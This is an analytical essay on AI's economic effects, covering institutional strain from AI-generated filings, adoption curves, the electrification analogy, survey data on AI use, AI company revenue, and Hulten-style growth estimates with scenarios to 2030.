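Stable averages may be misleading if institutions cope well until they reach their limit and then fail quickly. Shah and Levy explain why federal courts might be vulnerable. Congress fixes the number of judges, and courts cannot refuse to take cases. Queueing theory gives the argument a simple form. If one official handles cases that arrive at random, the average time a case spends in the system is

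T = S ÷ (1 − u)

where S is the average time needed to deal with a case and u is utilisation, the share of the official's time that is busy. At 80% utilisation, a case takes 5 times as long as the work itself. At 95%, it takes 20 times as long, and as utilisation approaches 100% the time grows without limit. Going from 80% to 95% takes only 19% more cases, but quadruples the time. This is an illustration and not a model of any real court, which has many judges and can vary the effort it puts into each case.

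| Institution | Change in load | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|
| US federal civil courts, Shah and Levy | Self-represented cases up 79%, all civil cases up 14% | No change in the share of self-represented cases resolved within 180 days |
| Employers, Ya Libnan | Applications per hire up from about 100 to 291 | Almost 25% longer to fill a post than before the pandemic |
| *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, Shah and Levy | Submissions five times the usual number | Closed to submissions temporarily in February 2023 |

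Only *Clarkesworld* failed suddenly, and it could recover because a magazine is allowed to turn authors away. If federal judges had been busy 80% of the time, 14% more cases would have raised their load to about 91%, and in the simple queue each case would have taken more than twice as long. No such delay appeared, even though self-represented cases generated 158% more filings, orders and other docket entries per court in their first 180 days. One reason may be that much of a lawsuit's length comes from the parties' deadlines. The added cases may also need less of a judge's time than average, or judges may be giving each case less attention, which duration figures would not show.

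By the same formula, delays double as utilisation rises from 80% to 90%, so an institution whose load rises gradually should slow down noticeably before it fails. The federal courts' steady pace is therefore mild evidence that they were not near their limit in 2025. When load multiplies within weeks, as it did at *Clarkesworld*, there is no such warning.

Employers avoided a long queue by reading less. Greenhouse says that only 5% of applications reach an interview, and 89% of the employers in its survey believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications looked fake or AI-written. The damage here is worse decisions, and measuring only waiting times would miss most of it.

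### Erosion or adaptation

Shah and Levy expect the pressure on courts to grow. By mid-2025, docket entries per case had risen from pre-ChatGPT levels by 38% in self-represented cases and 23% in cases with lawyers on both sides. Each side may keep answering the other's cheaper filings with more of its own, which would take up judges' time without settling more disputes. Shah and Levy also worry about government agencies, which must respond to every lawsuit but cannot easily hire more lawyers. Gorick Ng, a Harvard career adviser quoted in Ya Libnan's article, already sees a "collapse of trust" among job seekers, who assume employers' postings are fake and rejections are automated.

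Those who see successful adaptation can point to Charlotin's falling counts and steady hiring on Freelancer.com. Georgetown Law's response objects to the word "burden" because many of the new plaintiffs had no other way to reach a court. It also notes that self-represented parties now lose less often and settle slightly more often. Clear losses fell from 19% to 13% of resolved cases, but judges dismissed 63%, up from 60%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

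How quickly an institution adapted depended largely on who could change its rules. Employers on Freelancer.com took about a month, because each could stop trusting the proposals on their own. The National Institutes of Health took two months to put its limit into effect after deciding on it. Courts have been slower, and they have chosen not to use AI in ways that could add a lot of capacity. Shah and Levy report that current guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, and they suggest relaxing it so that judges can work faster too.

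## Why effects lag behind capability

AI's small effects on jobs and productivity have two possible explanations, and they lead to very different forecasts. AI may be weak, so that it adds little even where people use it. Or it may be strong, but people may hardly use it yet. In the simplest arithmetic,

effect on output = share of work done with AI × gain on that work

Output rises by 1% if AI improves 2% of all work by 50%, or if it improves 50% of all work by 2%. Wider use could multiply the effect by fifty in the first case, but could only double it in the second.

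Exposure scores give a rough idea of how much capability people leave unused. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five sets of scores. Scores based on what AI could do are consistently higher than scores based on what people use it for. But Slok notes that the theoretical scores ignore whether using AI would be worth the cost, so part of the gap may never close.

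### The S-shaped curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. Economists often describe this with the logistic curve:

P(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

P is the share of people or firms using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed, and t₀ is when use reaches half its ceiling. P grows at r·P·(1 − P/K) per year. While P is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the ceiling barely affects growth.

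The table shows two technologies that both start at 1% with r = 1. One has a ceiling of 30% and the other a ceiling of 90%.

| Year | Use with a 30% ceiling | Use with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 6% | 7% |
| 4 | 20% | 34% |
| 6 | 28% | 74% |
| 8 | 30% | 87% |

In year 2 the curves are less than one percentage point apart, a gap that a survey could easily miss. For AI, the ceiling on adoption depends largely on how many jobs it is good enough for, while the speed of adoption depends more on how quickly people and organisations change. Early adoption data are therefore poor evidence of whether AI is strong or weak. The ceiling can also rise while the technology spreads, because better models are useful to more people.

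### Electric motors in factories

Economists faced the same puzzle with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David replied with a parallel from electricity. Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but David noted that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in US factories, and that they needed about two more decades to reach half.

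*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories used power in the meantime. A steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

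Engineers later gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually gave each machine one. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. They could use lighter, single-storey buildings and change one department without stopping the others. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) links this redesign to a sudden rise in productivity in the 1920s. The table combines electric power figures from that paper and from David with an index of output per hour from Devine's data.

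| Year | Electric share of factory drive power | Manufacturing output per hour (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 128 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 220 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year while electricity's share rose tenfold, then by about 5.6% a year in the following decade. A forecaster in 1919 who judged electricity by its measured effects would have badly underestimated its later effects.

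Slow reorganisation explains only part of the delay. In the 1890s, steam was still cheaper than electricity for large plants, and electricity prices fell substantially only after about 1914. So for much of the period electricity was not good enough value, which is the "weak" explanation. Many owners also had old plants that still worked well, so replacing them would not have paid.

Changes in the labor market also contributed to the surge. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped to raise industrial wages by 50–70% relative to prices, and employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these changes and electrification in a decade of high investment. The dynamo case shows that a large effect can follow a long delay, but it does not establish that electricity is the right comparison for AI.

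### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work costs money before it brings any return, and official statistics miss much of what the money buys. David (2000) explains in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that national accounts include the wages of people who retrain staff or redesign a business, but do not count the resulting know-how as output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the "productivity J-curve".

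Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. For two years, five of them redesign the firm's work around AI, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5%, although the five are building something of value. In the third year they return to their usual jobs and the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity jumps by 16%, which overstates the gain because statisticians do not count the new know-how as an input to production. On a chart, measured productivity dips below its old level and then rises above it, like a letter J.

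The J-curve can explain a delay, but a dip in productivity is not evidence that a gain will follow, because a firm that wastes money on a failed redesign has the same dip. David warned that investment in a new technology may lead up "blind alleys". He weighed three explanations for the weak productivity growth of the computer age: statisticians were measuring badly, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the transition was slow. He preferred the third but accepted that measurement errors would also contribute.

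US productivity growth has risen since 2023, so the national figures do not show the dip expected from AI. Hidden investment may be too small to notice, or other causes may have outweighed it. Most firms do not report a dip either. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

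### How many firms and workers use AI

A Census Bureau survey, the main official source for the United States, asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share that had rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share is higher among larger firms, at 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49, according to Census data charted in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

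Other surveys have produced much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in the four countries they studied use AI. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small business owners who had completed its training programme. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

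| What the survey counts | Share using AI | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | 24.6% | September–October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | October 2026 | Willison |
| Individuals in the US who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | 69% | Published February 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
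| US small firms from a training programme | 86% | August 2026 | The Tribune |

Much of the difference comes from whether researchers count firms or workers. If nine firms with 10 employees each don't use AI and one firm with 110 does, then 10% of firms use AI but 55% of workers work at one that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Results also depend on who is surveyed, because an employee may use a chatbot without the owner's knowledge. Business owners who signed up for a training programme are also probably keener on new tools than most.

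Part of the apparent jump in firms' AI use since late 2025 comes from a change in the survey question. Until then, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and use had reached only 7–13%, depending on firm size. It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains. The adoption rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old question, and at an annual rate of about 49% from November 2025 to early October 2026 under the new one. This might be the start of the slowdown expected in an S-curve, but the two questions are too different to tell.

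Firms have become better at predicting their own AI adoption. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' plans with what they did. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

None of these shares measures how much work people do with AI. More than two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey use AI regularly, but they average 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. In the formula at the start of this section, the share of work done with AI is probably closer to a few per cent than to 25% or 40%. Counting only human hours may understate this share, though, because a programmer can now start an AI agent and leave it to work alone.

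### Computers and the internet

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) calls the speed of AI's adoption unprecedented. The share of US employees who use AI at work doubled from 20% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. The first mass-market personal computer went on sale in 1981, and most US homes didn't have one until about 20 years later.

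In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether generative AI has spread faster than the PC did. Generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs reached 20% within three. But trying a chatbot costs much less than buying a PC did, and in August 2024 AI accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Measured by hours of use, AI might have spread much more slowly than the PC.

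Their point about cost is convincing. AI also spread through computers and internet connections that people already had, which partly explains its fast start. But the estimate of hours is more than two years old, and use has grown since. AI has probably spread faster than the PC did when measured by how many people have tried it, but its lead in hours of use is uncertain.

### Limits on the speed of diffusion

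Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades even if the technology improves quickly. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products. Most effects come only when products spread, and a breakthrough in methods does not remove the limits on developing and spreading products.

Safety is one limit on how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor had previously studied about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, because complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. One hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, seemed accurate in tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Its developers had trained it partly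 on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use for early warning. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, enforce caution in areas like this.

Organisations also delay AI's effects, because people have to change their habits and workflows, and firms have to learn by experiment how to use the technology, as factory owners did with electricity. Much of what employees know is not in any document, so developers cannot simply train a model on it. Privacy concerns may also stop firms from sharing data. Where mistakes have serious consequences, AI has to learn slowly from real experience. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while the program AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours because it could lose without doing any harm.

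AI use has grown in health care even though the sector is heavily regulated. The share of US health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in the same eleven months in which the share of all businesses rose to 24.6%. These figures do not test the argument about safety, because the safety limit applies to tasks with serious consequences, while the Census question counts any business function, including writing letters or scheduling appointments. To test that limit, researchers would need to know how many clinics let AI influence treatment.

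### The argument from missing ability

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls it "cope" to blame slow diffusion for how little firms spend on AI. He argues that firms would adopt a truly human-level AI worker faster than they hire people. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes, and an employer could copy a good one instead of taking a risk on another applicant. Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join a new economy at once. If slow adoption does not explain the low spending, the models must lack something that employers need.

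Patel thinks AI models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model to do this. Patel replies that every laboratory prepares slides differently, and nobody can profitably train a new model for each small task. He argues that human workers are valuable because they don't need custom training for each one. He also notes that AI companies pay experts to teach models to use Excel and web browsers, which would be pointless if the models were about to learn these skills on their own.

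Byrnes's comparison fits a programmer better than a doctor, who usually needs a licence before practising in a new country. Licensing rules would also slow an AI doctor. The comparison is strongest for office jobs that require no licence, which include many of the jobs where language models are most useful.

The two sides mostly agree on the facts but classify them differently. Narayanan and Kapoor count unwritten company knowledge as a barrier to diffusion, while Patel says a capable worker would pick it up. Appel and colleagues found that missing context limits firms' use of Claude for complex work, and they suggest some firms may need costly changes to their data and organisation. A better model might make some of those changes unnecessary.

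If organisations are what limits AI's effects, today's effects are the early part of a gradual rise. If the limit is that models can't learn on the job, effects could stay small for years and then grow quickly once developers solve that problem. Patel is sceptical about current models, but he expects human-level AI within a decade or two and thinks its impact will be enormous.

### Revenue as evidence

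Patel's argument depends on how much customers pay. *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives OpenAI's own annualised revenue figures for 2024 and 2025. Later annualised figures come from *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026), *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

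| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Company figure |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company figure |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | About $70 billion | Unconfirmed, from unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Unconfirmed, from one unnamed source |

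The August figure fits OpenAI's earlier pace, since at its 2025 growth rate, revenue would have reached about $42 billion by then. The September figure would mean a 75% rise in under seven weeks, compared with about 17% at the 2025 rate. The two reports may define revenue differently, so the $70 billion figure deserves particular caution.

Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low for human-level AI, but the gap was closer to three. He put knowledge workers' pay at tens of trillions of dollars a year, and $20 trillion is a thousand times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. If the unconfirmed figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in about $135 billion a year, or 0.7% of $20 trillion. Patel had expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, so revenue is growing faster than he seems to have expected, though it is still far below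 the trillions he associates with human-level workers.

The growth in revenue does not settle whether ability or adoption was holding it back. OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and August 2026, while the share of US firms using AI rose by about 42% between November 2025 and early October 2026. So much of the growth probably came from existing customers spending more, along with consumers and foreign firms. Patel could attribute the higher spending to more capable models, while Narayanan and Kapoor could attribute it to customers learning where AI helps. Fast growth from a small base also fits the early part of an S-curve, which makes it hard to use revenue to predict when transformative AI will arrive.

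Low AI revenue is also weaker evidence of limited capability than Patel suggests, because competition can push prices far below the value of the work. Patel expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the price of a task tends to collapse once machines can do it. A model that could do a $100,000 job might therefore sell for a small fraction of that. But if firms were replacing workers with cheap AI on a large scale, total employment would have fallen, and it has not.

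Low adoption doesn't seem to be the only thing holding AI back, because AI's effects have been limited even among some people who use it heavily. Danish employees who used chatbots every day earned no more as a result, at least up to the end of 2024. Programmers wrote far more code with AI but released only somewhat more software. These results are still compatible with AI being strong but used in badly organised workplaces, as when textile mills used electric motors to turn their old shafts.

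New firms could help separate these explanations, because they have no old way of working to replace. If reorganisation is the main obstacle, firms built around AI from the start should pull well ahead of established competitors. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms use AI more, but productive firms may simply be quicker to adopt new tools.

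## Adding up task effects into economic growth

Multiplying the share of work done with AI by the gain on that work gives a rough estimate of the gain for the whole economy. Economists use a more exact version, whose estimates range from a gain of under 1% over ten years to a one-time rise of 18%, depending on the inputs. This method works well while AI makes moderate savings on a small share of work, as it does now. If AI takes over a large share of work very cheaply, the outcome depends mostly on the tasks it still cannot do, and data from 2026 contain little information about how much those tasks would hold growth back.

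### Hulten's formula

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that when one part of an efficient economy becomes cheaper to run, total factor productivity rises by roughly that part's share of spending times the cost saving. If ωᵢ is task i's share of all spending and cᵢ is the fraction by which its cost falls, then

gain in total factor productivity ≈ Σᵢ ωᵢ·cᵢ

Suppose an economy spends £100, of which £10 goes on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper. The same output now costs £98, and the £2 saved can produce about 2% more. People may also buy more bookkeeping at the lower price. The formula can leave this out when the price change is small, because the extra bookkeeping is worth only slightly more than it costs, but not when the change is large.

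Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the formula in four steps:

1. About 20% of US work, weighted by pay, consists of tasks exposed to AI.
2. Using AI would be worth the cost for about 23% of that work within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all work (0.20 × 0.23).
3. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task, and labour is about 57% of total cost, so total cost falls by about 15% (0.27 × 0.57).
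4. The gain is 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7% over ten years.

The abstract of the first draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives an upper limit of 0.71%, which the published version lowers to 0.66%. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the trials behind the 27% covered tasks that are easy to learn. Shenk explains that easy tasks, such as transcribing audio, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, have neither, so AI can only imitate what an average person does.

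The 23% in step 2 is the weakest number because it comes from research on computer vision, the automated analysis of images, and language models cost much less to adapt to a new task. A smaller problem is that the 27% averages two different measures, from a trial in which workers handled about 15% more customer enquiries an hour and one in which writers took 40% less time. A 40% cut in time means 67% more output per hour. Converting both to the same scale would raise Acemoglu's result by only about a fifth.

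### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, reran Acemoglu's calculation with their own reading of the evidence. Their column *What AI means for growth and jobs* reports a result of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The low end is Acemoglu's own estimate, and the high end is about 18 times as large. The table shows how inputs can produce the high end, which its second row reproduces as an illustration. The last row is a forecast, quoted in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), that assumes AI makes all cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy's value added.

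| Calculation | Work exposed | Share of it worth doing with AI | Saving or gain on that work | Labour's share of cost | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% over ten years |
| Inputs that reach Aghion and Bunel's upper end | 68% | 80% | 40% | 57% | 12.4% over ten years |
| All cognitive work | 60% | 100% | 30% | Already counted | 18%, once AI is in full use |

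The gap between the first two rows comes from several inputs combined. Acemoglu's total would rise to about 2.4% if only exposure were raised to 68%, to 2.5% if only the share worth doing were raised to 80%, and to 1.1% if only the saving were raised to 40%. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a forecaster who is moderately optimistic about each one ends up with a very optimistic total.

Other pairs of forecasts do differ in only one input. *AI Economics* (2026) puts Acemoglu's estimate and one by Anthropic into the same formula and finds that the two use nearly identical figures for the amount of work affected and for labour's share, so the whole difference comes from the gain per task. Anthropic estimates from conversations with Claude that AI makes tasks about five times faster, whereas reported gains from trials and leading firms are roughly 35% to 57%. Like METR's analysis of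 its own staff, estimates from conversations are probably too high because they include tasks that people would not have done without AI.

The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* also accounts for likely adoption rates and the links between industries that buy from each other. Its main estimates are that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 points to annual growth in output per worker, which also rises when firms invest in more equipment.

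Acemoglu's estimate may be too low. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Anthropic Institute, estimates that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work in the US economy and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. With labour at 60% of income and a productivity gain of 35% to 57% on that work, Hulten's formula gives a total gain so far of 0.25% to 0.4%, which would be between a third and a half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. The 1.4% estimate depends heavily on judgment, but AI would have to stop spreading soon for Acemoglu's total to hold.

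The formula also leaves out some of what AI might do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* lists four channels in Acemoglu's paper, including automating more tasks and making workers better at the tasks they keep. His numerical estimate applies only if AI's effects come from savings on existing tasks, so it would not count a new drug or a new industry.

### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task, or weak link, is one that AI cannot yet do. How much it holds back the rest of the economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is zero, no amount of extra typing makes up for a missing signature. If it is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their income on a kind of work as it becomes cheaper, so Hulten's formula, which uses today's spending shares, overstates the gain from very large cost savings.

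An extreme case shows how much bottlenecks matter. Suppose an economy has many equally important tasks and L workers, each of whom can produce one unit of any task. If the elasticity is one half, total output is

Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/yᵢ over all tasks)

where yᵢ is the amount of task i. Now let AI produce unlimited amounts of a share s of the tasks.

1. For the automated tasks, yᵢ is unlimited, so 1/yᵢ is zero.
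2. The L workers spread evenly over the other tasks, so each of those has yᵢ = L ÷ (1 − s).
3. The average of 1/yᵢ is therefore (1 − s) × (1 − s) ÷ L.
4. Output is Y = L ÷ (1 − s)².

If tasks cannot replace each other at all, output equals the amount of the scarcest task, which is L ÷ (1 − s). For any elasticity 0 ≤ σ < 1, output is Y = L ÷ (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)).

AI output is not free. If AI instead makes the automated tasks 100 times cheaper and uses the same resources as human work, the elasticity of one half gives Y = L ÷ (1 − s + s/10)². The table shows output relative to an economy without AI.

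| Share of tasks automated | No substitution, unlimited AI output | Elasticity of one half, unlimited AI output | Elasticity of one half, AI 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 28 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 84 |

The three cases are nearly the same when 10% of tasks are automated, but they differ by more than a hundredfold at 99%. An economist who measured the effect of AI perfectly at 10% would still not know which case applied. Most of the growth comes late. With unlimited AI output and an elasticity of one half, automating the first half of tasks multiplies output by 4, and automating the next 40% multiplies it by another 25.

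The last column shows how much the assumption of free AI matters, and the model simplifies in other ways:

- **Capital.** People who move into the remaining tasks need buildings and equipment. If millions of office workers became nurses, the country would also need more hospitals.
- **Energy.** AI needs chips and electricity, and people still do much of the work of producing them.
- **Demand.** The model assumes that people want the same mix of things however rich they become. If richer people spend more on care or live performance, the remaining tasks become more important.
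- **Workers.** Real people cannot switch freely between tasks. If nobody could move, output at an elasticity of one half would be only L ÷ (1 − s), and with no substitution it would not rise at all.

These omissions bias the model's growth estimate in different directions. AI could also help design better power stations or robots, which would remove bottlenecks that the model treats as permanent.

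### What past automation suggests

The economist Charles Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, has made the best-known case that weak links will slow AI's effect. Conversable Economist quotes his observation that desktop computers have about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet their users are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

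survival8's *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026), an unsigned summary of one of his talks, gives two further figures. Payments for computing power fell from just under 4.5% of US output in 2000 to about 3%, even though computers spread everywhere, which is what an elasticity below 1 predicts. And unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of output. With the formula above, the gain would be about 4% if programmers could move freely to other work. Either way it is small.

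The history of computers is good evidence that improving a fixed set of tasks brings limited gains, however large the improvement. It is weaker evidence about AI, because optimists expect the set of tasks it improves to grow.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, therefore tried to measure how automation has raised growth in the past. According to a Princeton summary of their work with the same title (Markus' Academy, 2026), automation accounts for about half of past growth. They explain that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. This matters for anyone looking for early signs, because the gain comes only afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimated in March 2026 that machines improved faster by at least 3 percentage points a year across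 the sectors they studied. At that rate, a machine that costs the same as a worker today will cost about a quarter less than the worker in ten years.

If AI follows this pattern, small savings now are normal, even for tasks where AI will eventually be far cheaper. But AI may not follow it, because Jones and Tonetti's result holds when automation is gradual. A model that could suddenly do an expensive job for a few pounds would save money from the first day. Their figures are also uncertain. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they put the difference at 5 points or more.

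To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti assume that the next tasks machines take over are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. This assumption favours growth because it removes some of the tightest bottlenecks first. Even so, growth rises very slowly if automation continues at its past pace. survival8 reports that it reaches 2.3% a year by 2050 and 50% only after centuries. Coey says the paper projects output 4% higher by 2040, while survival8 gives the date as 2050.

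In a faster simulation, machines improve by about 10% a year at every kind of task, and economic growth passes 25% by 2050. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in that simulation at 13% in 2040 and argues that this is too low. The author expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume and that weak links will constrain growth less.

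survival8 also reports that the simulated futures look much alike for about 75 years, whether machines eventually do everything or people keep some tasks for ever. This makes it hard to predict the final outcome from growth figures, but the speed is easier to observe. An economy in which every kind of machine improved by 10% a year would look very different from today's within 15 years.

### Scenarios to 2030

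In 2024, Korinek and Donghyun Suh replaced Acemoglu's division between easy and hard tasks with a continuous scale of complexity. In their model, machines can do ever more complex tasks as technology improves. If there is no upper limit to the complexity of human tasks, people may always have enough work and wages may keep rising. Wages collapse if there is a limit and machines reach it. The 18% annual growth that Shenk cites comes from their fastest scenarios. It is so high because those scenarios assume that the bottlenecks soon disappear, and it is not a measurement of any trend.

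Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for the Anthropic Institute, published in September 2026, compare low and high views in a single model. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employs 62% of US workers, and the elasticity of substitution is one half. The three scenarios start from almost the same position in mid-2026 and differ in how fast AI improves and spreads. The paper gives no probabilities for them.

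| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Output growth in the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
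| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of all work (0.30 × 0.40). Hulten's formula multiplies this by labour's 60% share of income and by a gain of 0.45 (the natural logarithm of 1.57), which gives a productivity gain of about 3.2%. The exact answer for this channel is 2.9%, so the formula still works fairly well. It overstates the gain by more in the extreme scenario, as expected when tasks are hard to replace.

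Output rises much more than productivity because firms invest in more capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than without AI, which adds about 5 points to output at capital's 40% share of income. The size of this effect depends on how readily investors supply money when returns rise. Korinek and colleagues assumed a stronger response than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, because a world market finances data centres and firms can build them in a year or two. If limits on power supply or chip production delayed construction, output would rise less.

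In the extreme scenario, many workers do badly even though the country is far richer. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs is 33.6% higher. Workers receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger, so total labour income hardly changes (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60) and nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital.

Growth of 15.4% is only about half of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The model excludes advances in robotics and has only a weak link from AI to research, so Korinek and colleagues think its estimate of AI's effect on research is probably a lower bound. It also leaves out the possibility that unemployment reduces spending and causes a recession.

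They also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and put the median answers into the model. The result was close to the substantial scenario, but opinions varied widely. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task suited to it, and 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

### What the data can settle

Each disagreement is about a particular input, and some inputs are much easier to measure than others.

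| Input | Lower view | Higher view | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can do | Acemoglu: about 20% exposed, and less than a quarter of that worth doing with AI | Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario: 50% by 2030 | About 14% by actual use, which does not show the eventual limit |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% by 2030 in the modest scenario | 60% by 2030 in the extreme scenario | About 10% in mid-2026, partly a judgment |
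| Gain where people use AI | 35% to 57%, from trials and leading firms | About fivefold, from Claude conversations | Trials are more reliable but date quickly |
| Elasticity of substitution | Below one half, Jones and Tonetti | Above 1, some studies of occupations | Almost none from AI itself |

The 14% is based only on use of Claude, so it may not represent AI use in general. It also gives half weight to use that only assists a worker and excludes tasks where use is rare. Korinek and colleagues took the figure for how much of that work people do with AI from surveys of firms, then reduced it because adopters use AI for only some of their tasks.

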